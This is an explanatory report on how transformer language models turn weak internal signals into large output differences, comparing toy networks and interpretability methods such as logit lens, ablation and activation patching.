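# How language models amplify weak internal signals into large output differences

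## What does it mean for a language model to amplify a signal?

A language model amplifies a signal when a small internal difference grows into a large difference in the output. The model takes in a text and gives every possible next word a score. Partway through, one part of the network may tilt the scores only slightly towards the right answer, even though the final scores favour it heavily. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal parts, have seen this pattern in several models but have no general explanation for it. Some of the growth may come from the network multiplying the small signal, and some from other parts of the network that would have favoured the right answer anyway.

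### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is hundreds long in small models and up to tens of thousands long in large ones. This vector is the start of the residual stream, a running sum at each token position to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

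Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions, so a head at the last token can copy information from an earlier token's stream. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and each adds its own vector to the stream. The MLP then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get a vector of the right size to add to the stream. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons. In this report, a *component* is one head, one MLP layer or one neuron that reads from the stream and adds to it.

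Components do not read the stream raw. A normalisation step first divides the vector by its overall size. In RMSNorm, the version in recent model families such as Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3, the divisor for a vector $z$ with $d$ entries is the root mean square of those entries:

$$\sigma(z) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} z_i^2}$$

The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix that gives one score, or *logit*, per vocabulary token. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and scales the results to sum to one, which gives probabilities.

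Write $z^0$ for the starting vector at a position, $a^l$ for everything the heads of layer $l$ add there, and $m^l$ for what that layer's MLP adds. After $L$ layers the stream is a plain sum, and the logits follow from it:

$$z^L = z^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a^l + m^l\right), \qquad \text{logits} = \frac{z^L}{\sigma(z^L)}\,W_U$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, with the learned weights of the final normalisation folded in. The sum can have thousands of terms. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum et al., 2023) studies Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model with 80 layers of 64 heads. Its 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs all add to the same vector.

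Researchers usually measure which answer a component favours by comparing two logits. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the *logit difference* is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer, such as "Paris". Because softmax exponentiates, a logit difference of 4 makes "Rome" about 55 times as probable as "Paris". The logit difference is the projection of the final, normalised stream onto a single vector, the "Rome" column of $W_U$ minus the "Paris" column (*Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, 2025). Every vector a component adds to the stream therefore adds some number, positive or negative, to the logit difference.

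Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component can easily change the logit difference by a fixed amount, such as +1, but cannot easily multiply it by a factor such as 1.5. Because the architecture adds by default, a claim that a component multiplies a signal needs its own evidence.

A signal is the part of a model's activations, the numbers its components compute, that differs between inputs calling for different answers. For example, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" call for different answers, but much of the model's activity is the same for both because both prompts are in English and about the location of a landmark. The signal is the part of the activations that differs between the two.

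### Two routes from a component to the output

A component's output stays in the stream until the unembedding reads it. On the way, every later component can read it too. Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, writes this split down for a head with output $a$, leaving normalisation aside:

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,a + W_U\,R(a)$$

where $R(a)$ stands for everything that later layers compute. The term $W_U\,a$ is the direct route and $W_U\,R(a)$ the indirect one. There is a trap in this notation, though. $R(a)$ also contains whatever the later layers would have added had the head been silent. The part that the head is responsible for is $R(a) - R(0)$, and much confusion about amplification comes from forgetting to subtract.

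*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) takes its definitions of direct and total effect from causal inference. A component's *direct effect* is how much the model's output changes when we change that component's output and hold every other component at its value from the original run. Its *total effect* is how much the model's output changes when we let all later components recompute. A component at an earlier token position has no direct effect on the next-word prediction, because its output can reach the last position only through attention heads, which are held fixed.

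Normalisation makes a component's direct effect slightly harder to define, because the component's output changes the divisor $\sigma$, which rescales everything else in the stream. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, count the response of the final normalisation as part of the direct effect. They subtract the component's output from the last stream vector, normalise again and compare the logits. Other work holds the divisor fixed and counts only the remaining effect as direct. The wider definition applies below unless otherwise stated.

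### Gain in a network of three components

Suppose a network has three components and no normalisation. Component A adds 0.2 to the logit difference in favour of the right answer. B takes A's output as input and adds 1.0, but it would add nothing if A's output were zero. C adds 2.8 and does not depend on A or B. The total logit difference is 0.2 + 1.0 + 2.8 = 4.0.

If we remove A, its own 0.2 disappears and so does B's 1.0, while C's contribution doesn't change. The logit difference drops to 2.8. A's direct effect is therefore 0.2, and its total effect is 1.2.

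*Gain* is the size of a signal's later effect divided by its original size. Here it is A's total effect divided by its direct effect, both in logits, so the gain is 1.2 / 0.2 = 6. Dividing the final 4.0 by A's 0.2 would give 20, which is too high because it counts C's contribution as A's. Probabilities would make A's effect look too small. If the two answers were the only candidates, removing A would lower the probability of the right one only from 98.2% to 94.3%.

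Other definitions of amplification give different numbers. *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (2026) defines it as the relative change in the logits per unit of relative change in the input. Applying the same idea to the small network, with A's output as the input, gives an amplification of 0.3, because removing all of A (a 100% change) moves the logit difference by 30%. The same network had a gain of 6 by the earlier definition, so a gain figure means little unless the reader knows which two quantities it compares.

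Gain varies widely among the components that have been measured. *Successor Heads* (2023) examines attention heads that step to the next item in an ordered series, such as from Monday to Tuesday, and finds that the largest part of their effect is direct, which puts their gain near 1. In a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, McGrath and colleagues found that when they removed an attention layer in the middle of the network, later layers made up for roughly 70% of the lost logits, which gives a gain of about 0.3. Early layers in the same model had large total effects and almost no direct effect.

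Those early layers are an example of where the ratio stops being useful. If A wrote 0.001 instead of 0.2 and B still wrote 1.0, the gain would be 1,001, and a tiny error in measuring A would change it by hundreds. If A wrote −0.2, against the right answer, and B still wrote +1.0, the total effect would be 0.8 and the gain would be −4, which can't be read as a strength of amplification. If A wrote +0.2 and B responded with −0.2, the gain would be zero even though both components had an effect. Lieberum and colleagues warn that indirect effects can cancel or reverse direct ones in this way.

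The same problem arises in medical and social research, where statisticians report the *proportion mediated*, the indirect effect divided by the total effect. This proportion equals 1 − 1/gain, so it carries the same information as the gain. For A it is five sixths. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, a review of published studies, notes that the proportion has no meaningful interpretation when it falls below zero or rises above one, as it sometimes does, and that it can be large even when the underlying effects are trivial. *manymome*, a software package for such analyses, computes it only when all the effects have the same sign. For a language model, it is safest to report the direct and total effects side by side, and to divide them only when the direct effect is clearly different from zero and has the same sign as the total.

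### Four processes that look the same from outside

At least four processes could explain why a small signal in the middle of the network is followed by a large logit difference at the end. In *multiplication*, later components respond in proportion to the signal. In *triggering*, the signal crosses a threshold and switches on a later component. In *accumulation*, later layers add support they would have added anyway. In *rescaling*, every logit difference grows by the same factor.

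The small network can be set up to run each of them. In every row of the table, A supplies 0.2 of a final logit difference of 4.0, so the networks are indistinguishable until an experimenter changes A's signal.

| Process | Rule in the small network | Signal doubled | Signal halved | Signal removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | B writes five times A's signal | 5.2 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Triggering | B writes 1.0 if A's signal exceeds 0.15, otherwise nothing | 4.2 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
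| Accumulation | B writes 1.0 whatever A does | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Rescaling | A writes 0.1, the others 1.9, and a last step doubles every logit | 4.2 | 3.9 | 3.8 |

Multiplication makes every change in A's output, up or down, six times as large at the end. Few experiments have tried this directly on a real model. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports one, on a model at a point in training when it scored below chance on its task. If one attention head was already doing the right operation but too weakly, strengthening its output should have helped. Multiplying the output by 2, 4, 8 or 16 left accuracy below chance. The paper concludes that the head in the fully trained model performs a changed computation, rather than a stronger version of the earlier one.

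Triggering has no single gain. Removing A lowers the output by 1.2, as it does under multiplication, and an experimenter who stopped there would report a gain of 6. But doubling A adds only A's own extra 0.2, while halving it lowers the output by 1.1, eleven times the change in A. A real neuron has a softer threshold than the one in the table, so its behaviour lies between the multiplication and triggering rows. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) reports a likely case of triggering, a head that directly supplies under 1% of the output but whose removal weakens later heads. Some apparent thresholds, however, come from the metric rather than the network. If an experimenter measures only whether the right answer ranks first, the result jumps when the logit difference passes zero, even if everything inside the network changed smoothly.

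Accumulation has a gain of 1, but it is the easiest process to mistake for amplification, because the logit difference climbs from 0.2 to 1.2 to 4.0 across the layers whether or not B depends on A. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a token that enters the top 20 candidates at layer 6 of a 12-layer model and is then "progressively amplified" to first place. The token would also rise in rank if the later layers had each reached the same answer independently. Real models do contain such independent layers. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped layers of Llama 3.1 70B one at a time and found that those in the second half matter for the prediction but have little influence on what the other layers compute.

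A sum of vectors can never be longer than the combined lengths of its parts, which gives a partial check on whether addition alone can explain a large effect. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) compares the disturbance caused by merging models with this limit. The disturbance was 1.0 to 1.7 times the limit on plain prompts and 3.8 to 4.1 times on prompts with an instruction wrapper, more than independent additions could produce. The analysis is exploratory, and it measures the length of a vector, which may or may not favour any particular answer.

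Rescaling and accumulation give the same numbers in the table, so telling them apart requires looking at other pairs of tokens. Under rescaling, two wrong answers whose logits differed by 0.5 before the last step differ by 1.0 after it. The model's confidence changes, but the ranking of the tokens does not. A component can also set the scale itself, in which case removing it changes every logit difference by the same percentage. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) reports neurons that come close to this. They write large vectors in directions that barely affect the logits through the unembedding. This raises the divisor of the final normalisation, which shrinks all the logits together. When the divisor was frozen, some of these neurons lost most of their effect. A component can therefore have a large total effect and a small direct effect, on that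 narrower definition of "direct", without anything having amplified a signal for a particular answer.

No single intervention distinguishes all four processes. Removing the signal gives 2.8 for both multiplication and triggering, while doubling it gives 4.2 for every process except multiplication. Real components can also combine processes, for example by multiplying a weak signal up to some point, beyond which further increases in the signal have no effect.

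### A signal can be a code that later layers translate

A's output need not point even partly at the right answer, though so far we have described it in logits as if it did. Let $u$ be the "Rome" column of the unembedding minus the "Paris" column, and let $w$ be the vector that a component adds to the stream. If we hold the final divisor fixed, the direct effect is the dot product $w \cdot u$ divided by that divisor. If $w$ is at a right angle to $u$, the direct effect is zero, however long $w$ is.

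A later component, however, has its own input weights, which read along some other direction $r$ rather than $u$, and $w \cdot r$ can be large. The component can then write along $u$. In that case the early signal encoded the right answer, and the later component translated it. Suppose $w$ has length 3 and the translated vector has length 1. The signal's length has shrunk to a third, but its effect on the logits has grown from zero, so the gain in that effect is undefined. "Correctly directed" can therefore only mean that a signal leads to the right answer once the later layers have processed it.

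Elhage and colleagues found that the unembedding interacts mostly with a relatively small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for layers to pass information to one another. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) stresses that reading a vector through the unembedding cannot detect the effects that the vector has through later layers.

Lieberum and colleagues traced an example in Chinchilla 70B, using multiple-choice questions with options labelled A to D. Head 18 in layer 24 moves information from the text of the correct option to the last token. Later heads, which they call "correct letter" heads, use that information to select which label to attend to, and copy that letter to the output. Most of the early head's large total effect comes through these later heads. The information it passes on seems closer to "the Nth item in the list" than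 to a letter, but that description only partly predicted how the later heads behaved when the researchers changed the labels.

Heimersheim and Nanda would call a pure case of this *mediation*, where A affects the output only through B. They reserve "amplification" for the arrangement in the three-component network, where A also has an effect of its own and B boosts it. Changing one component at a time gives the same result for both arrangements, so an experimenter has to intervene on the separate connections to tell them apart.

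Middle layers can hold content that is not about the next word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a readout from Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 while the model counted to five. The middle layers carried concepts such as "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The readout shifted to the predicted next token only in the last few layers.

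## How is amplification measured, and what does each method miss?

Researchers cannot measure amplification directly, so they infer it by comparing estimates of how much each component contributes to an answer, or of how strongly the residual stream supports that answer after each layer. These estimates vary greatly with the method used. For the three-component network above, the common methods' estimates for A range from 0.2 to 4.0.

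Some of these methods compare two prompts, so the example needs a second one. Suppose that on the second prompt A writes nothing, so B writes nothing either. C still writes 2.8, perhaps because it promotes a common word regardless of the prompt. The logit difference is then 2.8 instead of 4.0.

| Method | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
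| Ablation (setting the output to zero) | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Activation patching | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Path patching | 0.2 directly, 1.0 through B | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Attribution patching, if B multiplies | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Attribution patching, if B has a threshold | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Logit lens, read just after the component | 0.2 | 1.2 | 4.0 | – |
| Tuned lens, read just after the component | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | – |

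### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution scores a component $c$ by its direct effect in the narrower sense, the dot product of its output $w_c$ and the answer direction $u$ with the final divisor held fixed:

$$\text{DLA}(c) = \frac{w_c \cdot u}{\sigma(z^L)}$$

*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) explains that fixing the divisor makes the final normalisation linear, so the components' contributions add up to the model's actual output. A single run of the model gives every component's score.

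The method can show where a difference grows without showing how. *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning* (2026) studies a one-layer transformer that plans paths through a graph and outputs an abort token when the path contains an invalid step. On such paths, everything before the MLP contributed −0.68 to the abort logit, and the MLP contributed +29.6. When the researchers swapped the previous node to make the last step valid, the contributions became −1.15 and +1.5. The contributions for the two inputs differed by 0.47 logits before the MLP and by 28.1 logits at its output. The MLP's only input is the residual stream before it, so that stream must already have contained the information that produced the larger difference.

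The MLP may simply have converted a difference that was already large, but barely affected the logits through the unembedding, into a form that affects them more. Dividing 28.1 by 0.47 therefore doesn't show that the MLP amplified the signal sixtyfold.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, analyse what this kind of score leaves out. They use it to find attention heads that retrieve an answer from a long text when the model must infer the answer rather than copy it. They identify three sources of error:

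- **Final rescaling.** Their score omits the final normalisation altogether. This distorts the size of the scores from one generated token to the next, but it hardly affects the ranking of heads at a single token.
- **Later attention.** Later heads can enlarge a head's contribution or cancel it. If they cancel it, the score may even have the wrong sign.
- **Nonlinear MLP steps.** If a head writes a code that an MLP later turns into the answer, the head's direct score can be close to zero. This is the most serious error for early heads.

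They argue that a learned linear correction can in principle repair the errors from rescaling and attention, but not the error from MLPs. For attention, the correction can work only while later heads keep attending to the same tokens, because a head's output can also change where later heads attend, and that response is not linear.

Direct contributions also cancel on a large scale. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 small design and scored its 46,080 components, each a single neuron or one channel of an attention head. For a typical prediction, the contributions against the predicted token were twenty times as large as the net contribution in its favour. With signs counted, 53 components accounted for 90% of the net, but it took 23,971 to account for 90% of the total absolute size. A ranking that ignores signs therefore mostly describes contributions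 that cancel. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports a small example of such opposition in a model instructed not to use a certain word, where the last attention layers pushed against the forbidden word while the MLPs pushed towards it.

### Logit lens, tuned lens and probes

The logit lens treats the stream after layer $l$ as if it were the final one. It applies the last normalisation and the unembedding straight away, as though the remaining layers added nothing:

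$$\text{LogitLens}(z^l) = \frac{z^l}{\sigma(z^l)}\,W_U$$

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, with plots of GPT-2's best guess after each layer. To follow one answer against another, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, compute

$$\Delta_l = \log p_l(\text{right}) - \log p_l(\text{wrong})$$

where $p_l$ is the probability that the lens gives after layer $l$. This equals the logit difference, because the two probabilities share the same softmax denominator. On questions such as the capital of Illinois, OLMo-2 13B favoured the largest city (Chicago) in its middle layers and the true capital (Springfield) in later ones. Hu and colleagues interpret the pattern as two-stage processing. Accumulation would produce the same curve, however.

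A rising curve can also mean that the signal has only become easier for the lens to read. Suppose a signal has length 3 and starts at a right angle to $u$, which has length 1. Each of the next three layers turns the signal 30 degrees towards $u$. Leaving normalisation aside, the lens gives 0, then 1.5, 2.6 and 3.0. The signal's length stays at 3 throughout, and removing it at any of the four points would lower the final logit difference by the same 3.0. In the same post, nostalgebraist notes that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still perform the same computation, in which case the lens would give nonsense.

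The logit lens can be misleading in real models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, compared each token's average probability under the logit lens with its average probability in the output of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The two differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by only 0.0068 bits. In two other models, the lens's top token in more than half the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible next word.

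Their alternative, the tuned lens, adds a learned correction for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(z^l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l z^l + b_l)$$

The researchers train the matrix $A_l$ and the vector $b_l$ so that the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible. In the small network, if A writes either 0 or 0.2 depending on the prompt, the tuned lens learns to turn 0 into 2.8 and 0.2 into 4.0. Its curve is flat at 4.0 from the start, whereas the plain lens's curve rises twentyfold.

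Neither curve shows whether B responds to A. The tuned lens's training depends only on correlation, so it would learn the same correction if B wrote 1.0 on the same prompts without being affected by A. Belrose and colleagues ran a causal check by removing from the model the directions that most influenced the tuned lens. These directions tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output too. This is evidence that the lens relies on features the model uses, but it does not identify which later component responds to them.

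A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the activations at each layer. For a linear probe with weights $v_l$ and offset $c_l$, the margin is the distance of an activation from the boundary between the two answers:

$$m_l = \frac{y\,(v_l \cdot z^l + c_l)}{\lVert v_l \rVert}$$

Here $y$ is +1 for one answer and −1 for the other. The researchers fit a new probe at every layer, so rotation does not distort the margin. But if the whole stream doubles in length, the margin doubles too, even though the next normalisation undoes the change. Accuracy can rise even when the signal stays the same size. Suppose the averages for the two answers stay 2 units apart while the spread around each shrinks from 4 units to 1. For bell-shaped distributions, the best probe's accuracy rises from about 60% to 84%.

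A probe can also pick up information that the model does not use. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) follows six models through training and concludes that internal representations become readable before they have causal effects. The researchers edited representations at eight points in each model's training and compared the effects with those of random edits of the same size. In 43 of the 48 cases, the effect was within two standard deviations of that of random edits, and only one of the other five was positive. These results concern training time rather than depth, but at any layer, a probe can read information that the model does not use.

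### Ablation

Ablation measures a component's total effect. If $\Delta$ is the normal logit difference and $\Delta_{c \to r}$ is the one that results when we replace component $c$'s output with $r$, then

$$\text{TE}(c) = \Delta - \Delta_{c \to r}$$

With $r$ set to zero, the total effects in the small network sum to 5.0, but the logit difference is only 4.0, because the 1.0 that B writes in response to A counts as both B's effect and A's. Removing A and B together lowers the logit difference by 1.2, not by 2.2, the sum of their separate effects. Effects overlap in real models too. *Accordion* (2026) studied a model that runs some layers twice. Removing the second pass through three adjacent layers together raised the loss by only a third as much as the three single removals combined.

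The measured effect also depends on the replacement value. Many researchers use the component's average output, which removes what is specific to the prompt but keeps the activation at a typical size. If A writes 0.2 on half of all prompts and nothing on the rest, its average is 0.1. Replacing 0.2 with 0.1 lowers the output by 0.6 logits if B multiplies, and by 1.1 if B has the threshold of 0.15 from earlier. Replacing it with zero lowers the output by 1.2 logits in both cases.

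The measured effect of removing components also depends on which output is measured. Removing components tends to shrink the final divisor, which enlarges all the logits. Oskin compared the drop in the predicted token's logit with the drop in its lead over the nearest competing token. When the median number of components was removed from GPT-2, the two measures gave opposite results in 39% of cases about whether the removal had helped or hurt the prediction. It is therefore safer to report total effects as logit differences.

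Oskin also used ablation to test direct attribution. In the 12-layer model, removing the 4, 16 or 64 components with the highest direct scores lowered the predicted token's logit by only 42%, 50% and 47%, respectively, of the amount the scores implied. Each group therefore had a gain of about 0.5, and later components made up for the rest of the loss (self-repair).

In another comparison, direct attribution over-credited the later layers. It attributed about twice as much contribution to the later half of the layers as to the earlier half, but removing the 16 strongest components changed 32% of predictions in the later half and 29% in the earlier half. Oskin attributes this to late components writing more directly in the directions that the unembedding reads.

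The result fits the idea that early components gain much of their effect through later ones, but it is weak evidence for amplification. Oskin counted how often the top token changed, which does not measure how many logits an early component gained. Oskin also chose the early components by their direct scores, which excluded any component that acts only through others. Oskin adds that other models do not always show the same imbalance.

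### Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching replaces one activation in a run with the corresponding activation from a run on another prompt. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the answer is "Mary". In the second prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". Patching isolates the signal because replacing activity that is the same for both prompts changes nothing. This is why C scores zero in the table, although ablation gives it 2.8.

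Researchers often express the result as the share of the gap between the two prompts that a patch closes. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), on models that classify elliptic curves, uses the formula

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

"Clean" refers to the prompt with the right answer and "corrupted" to the altered one. A recovers the whole gap of 1.2 and B recovers 83% of it. Nanda warns that such percentages can mislead when the two prompts are mirror images. If the logit difference runs from −3 to +3, for example, a patch that set all the logits to zero would bring the difference to 0 and so count as recovering half the gap.

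The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Patching a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, while patching a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the original was necessary. These tests can give different results if, for example, B needs both A and another component, D, which is active only on the clean prompt and writes nothing to the logits itself. Patching A's output into the corrupted run then adds only A's own 0.2, a gain of 1, but removing it from the clean run subtracts 1.2, a gain of 6. If either A or D is enough to activate B, the two results swap. An experimenter who patches in only one direction can therefore miss the amplification entirely.

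Gema and colleagues compared single-head patching with their direct scores. The top ten heads from each method had only two in common in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B, although most of the heads in both lists were in the upper layers. In Gemma-3-12B, several heads in the first layer had high direct scores, but patching them had no notable effect. The researchers could not tell whether later layers had cancelled these heads' output or other heads had compensated for the patch.

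The direct scores still identified heads that mattered as a group. Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B lowered a measure of overlap with the correct answer from 0.401 to zero, while disabling random heads never lowered it below 0.358. Patching also takes about a hundred times as much compute in these models, because each head needs its own run.

Path patching goes further and changes A's output only where one chosen later component reads it. Changing what the unembedding reads from A gives 0.2, and changing what B reads gives 1.0. B gets zero in the table because it adds nothing that doesn't start with A. Each complete path counts once, so the sum is 1.2, exactly the gap between the two prompts. (If B needed both A and D, the split between them would depend on the order of the patches.)

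Measuring how much of an earlier component's effect passes through a later one is the most direct way to show that the later component boosts it. Oskin inserted an artificial signal two layers below an existing neuron and found that 86% of the signal's effect passed through that neuron. The method is difficult to apply to a whole model because there are so many paths. Chinchilla 70B has about 13 million pairs of attention heads in different layers, not counting MLPs and longer routes.

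### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates every patch at once from gradients. Nanda's formula multiplies the change in an activation $a$ by the slope of the logit difference at the corrupted run:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial a}\right|_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Attribution patching approximates the effect of patching every component with two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda estimates that, for every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, this takes 30,000 times less compute than patching each one separately.

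The estimate is accurate only if the response is close to a straight line. If B writes five times A's signal, the slope is 6 (1 from A directly and 5 through B), and the estimate is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. If B has a threshold, a tiny increase in A near zero doesn't change B's output, so the slope is 1 and the estimate is 0.2. A large gap between the estimate and the effect of the real patch therefore suggests a threshold or some other nonlinearity. In GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the estimates were good for the outputs of individual heads but poor for the first MLP and the whole residual stream, where a patch is a large change.

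Gradients can also distort the comparison between early and late layers, in the opposite direction from direct attribution. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) compared a gradient-based score with ablation in transformers that reverse or sort sequences. The rank correlation was 0.72 for reversal but 0.27 for sorting, and the gradients overvalued early components. But part of the disagreement may come from ablating components one at a time. When Ye removed the overvalued components together, the damage was 14 times the amount predicted from removing each one alone.

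### Telling the four processes apart

In the small network, a suitable pair of measurements can identify each of the four processes.

| Process | Pair of measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Double A's output; halve it | The logit difference changes by +1.2 and −0.6, six times the change in A both ways |
| Triggering | Remove A's output; double it | Removal costs 1.2, but doubling adds only A's own 0.2 |
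| Accumulation | Follow the logit lens through the layers; remove A's output | The lens rises from 0.2 to 4.0, but removal costs only the 0.2 that A wrote |
| Rescaling | Compare right and wrong answers before and after the last step; do the same for two unrelated wrong answers | Both differences double |

In a real model, the test for rescaling should come first, because a change in the final divisor affects the results of all the other tests.

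## Which parts of a transformer can enlarge a signal?

The residual stream only adds component outputs together, so any multiplication has to happen inside a component or in the normalisation before it. Components can enlarge a signal in five ways. A neuron can write back along the direction it reads, and a gated neuron can multiply two readings of the stream. A small change in attention scores can shift a head's attention to another position, a head can copy a signal from another position, and any component can translate a signal into a direction that the unembedding reads. Normalisation acts on the whole stream at once, so the next section covers it under rescaling.

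### Neurons that write back what they read

Let $s$ be a vector of length 1 that points along the signal, and let $x$ be the signal's size. Neuron $i$ reads the stream with input weights $r_i$, applies a nonlinear function $\phi$, and writes the result along its output weights $o_i$. A small signal changes the neuron's activation by $\phi'_i\,(r_i \cdot s)\,x$, where $\phi'_i$ is the slope of $\phi$ at the neuron's current input. The part of the neuron's output that lies along $s$ changes by that amount times $o_i \cdot s$. Leaving normalisation aside, the size of the signal after the layer divided by its size before is

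$$g = 1 + \sum_i \phi'_i\,(r_i \cdot s)\,(o_i \cdot s)$$

The 1 stands for the original signal, which stays in the stream. Suppose two neurons each have a slope of 1 and read and write dot products of 0.2. Each adds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so together they increase the signal by 8%. A third neuron with the same slope, a read dot product of 0.2 and a write dot product of −0.2 would cancel the contribution of one of them.

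If each layer enlarges a signal by 8%, the change is hard to notice in one layer, but after 20 layers the signal is $1.08^{20} \approx 4.7$ times its original size. That is close to the fivefold rise that researchers have observed in a game-playing model. If each layer added a fixed 8% of the original size, the signal would reach 2.6 times its starting value. A small error in the rate changes the compounded result considerably. At 4% per layer, the signal reaches 2.2 times its original size, and if each layer shrinks it by 8%, only 19% remains after 20 layers. Compounding requires each layer to write along a direction that the following layers read.

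The usual choices of $\phi$ (ReLU, GELU and Swish) are close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to a straight line for strongly positive ones. A neuron far below its threshold therefore doesn't respond to a weak signal, while one far above it responds with a slope near 1, and $\phi$ sets no upper limit on its output. Normalisation limits the output instead, because the neuron's input effectively depends on the signal's share of the stream. When the signal is a tenth as long as the rest of the stream and at a right angle to it, doubling the signal raises its contribution to the neuron's input by 97%. When the signal is twice as long as the rest, doubling it raises that contribution by only 8%. Growth then stops compounding, because each layer adds roughly the same amount as the one before.

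### Gated neurons multiply two readings

Most recent models use gated neurons, which read the stream twice. One set of weights gives a gate reading $g_i$ and another gives a linear reading $h_i$. The neuron's activation is their product, after the gate has passed through Swish or a similar function:

$$\text{activation}_i = \text{Swish}(g_i)\,h_i, \qquad \text{Swish}(t) = \frac{t}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Suppose a signal of size $x$ adds $\alpha x$ to the gate reading and $\beta x$ to the linear reading. If the gate reading is well above zero, Swish changes it very little, and the activation is approximately

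$$(g_0 + \alpha x)(h_0 + \beta x) = g_0 h_0 + (g_0\beta + h_0\alpha)\,x + \alpha\beta\,x^2$$

where $g_0$ and $h_0$ are the readings without the signal. If only one of the two readings responds to the signal, either $\alpha$ or $\beta$ is zero and the response is a straight line. The other reading then sets how steep the line is. A component that opens the gate can therefore raise the gain of a signal that it does not carry itself.

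If both readings respond to the signal, the activation includes a squared term, which amplifies strong signals more than weak ones. In a neuron with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and no other input, signals of 0.1, 1 and 4 produce activations of 0.005, 0.73 and 15.7, or 5%, 73% and 393% of the signal. A weak signal therefore gains almost nothing from squaring unless another input has already opened the gate. The response is also one-sided. A signal of −4 closes the gate and produces an activation of only 0.3, so a signal that is positive for "Rome" and negative for "Paris" would grow only on the "Rome" prompts.

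*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, by Gerstner and Schütze (2025), gives some idea of whether MLP neurons typically enlarge or shrink signals. They compared the weights of every MLP neuron in 12 gated models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. Their main measure is the cosine between a neuron's linear input weights and its output weights. When a neuron's gate is open, a positive cosine means the neuron enlarges signals on average over all directions, and a negative cosine means it shrinks them.

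In every model, the median cosine was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons wrote roughly along a direction they read, and in layers 7 to 11 about half did. In more than 80% of these neurons, the output matched the linear weights and the gate read a different direction. Such a neuron responds linearly to a signal along the linear weights, with a slope set by the gate. The compounding in the 8% example is therefore plausible in the early-middle layers, but the weights suggest that signals shrink in the last layers.

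A neuron can produce a squared response even when its gate and linear weights are close to perpendicular, as they were in most neurons. A signal halfway between two perpendicular directions has a cosine of about 0.7 with each, so it moves both readings and produces a squared term. Gerstner and Schütze call this "double checking". Their example is an OLMo-7B neuron that promotes the word "well" when both of its readings already indicate "well". The neuron's largest activation in their sample came after "Oh".

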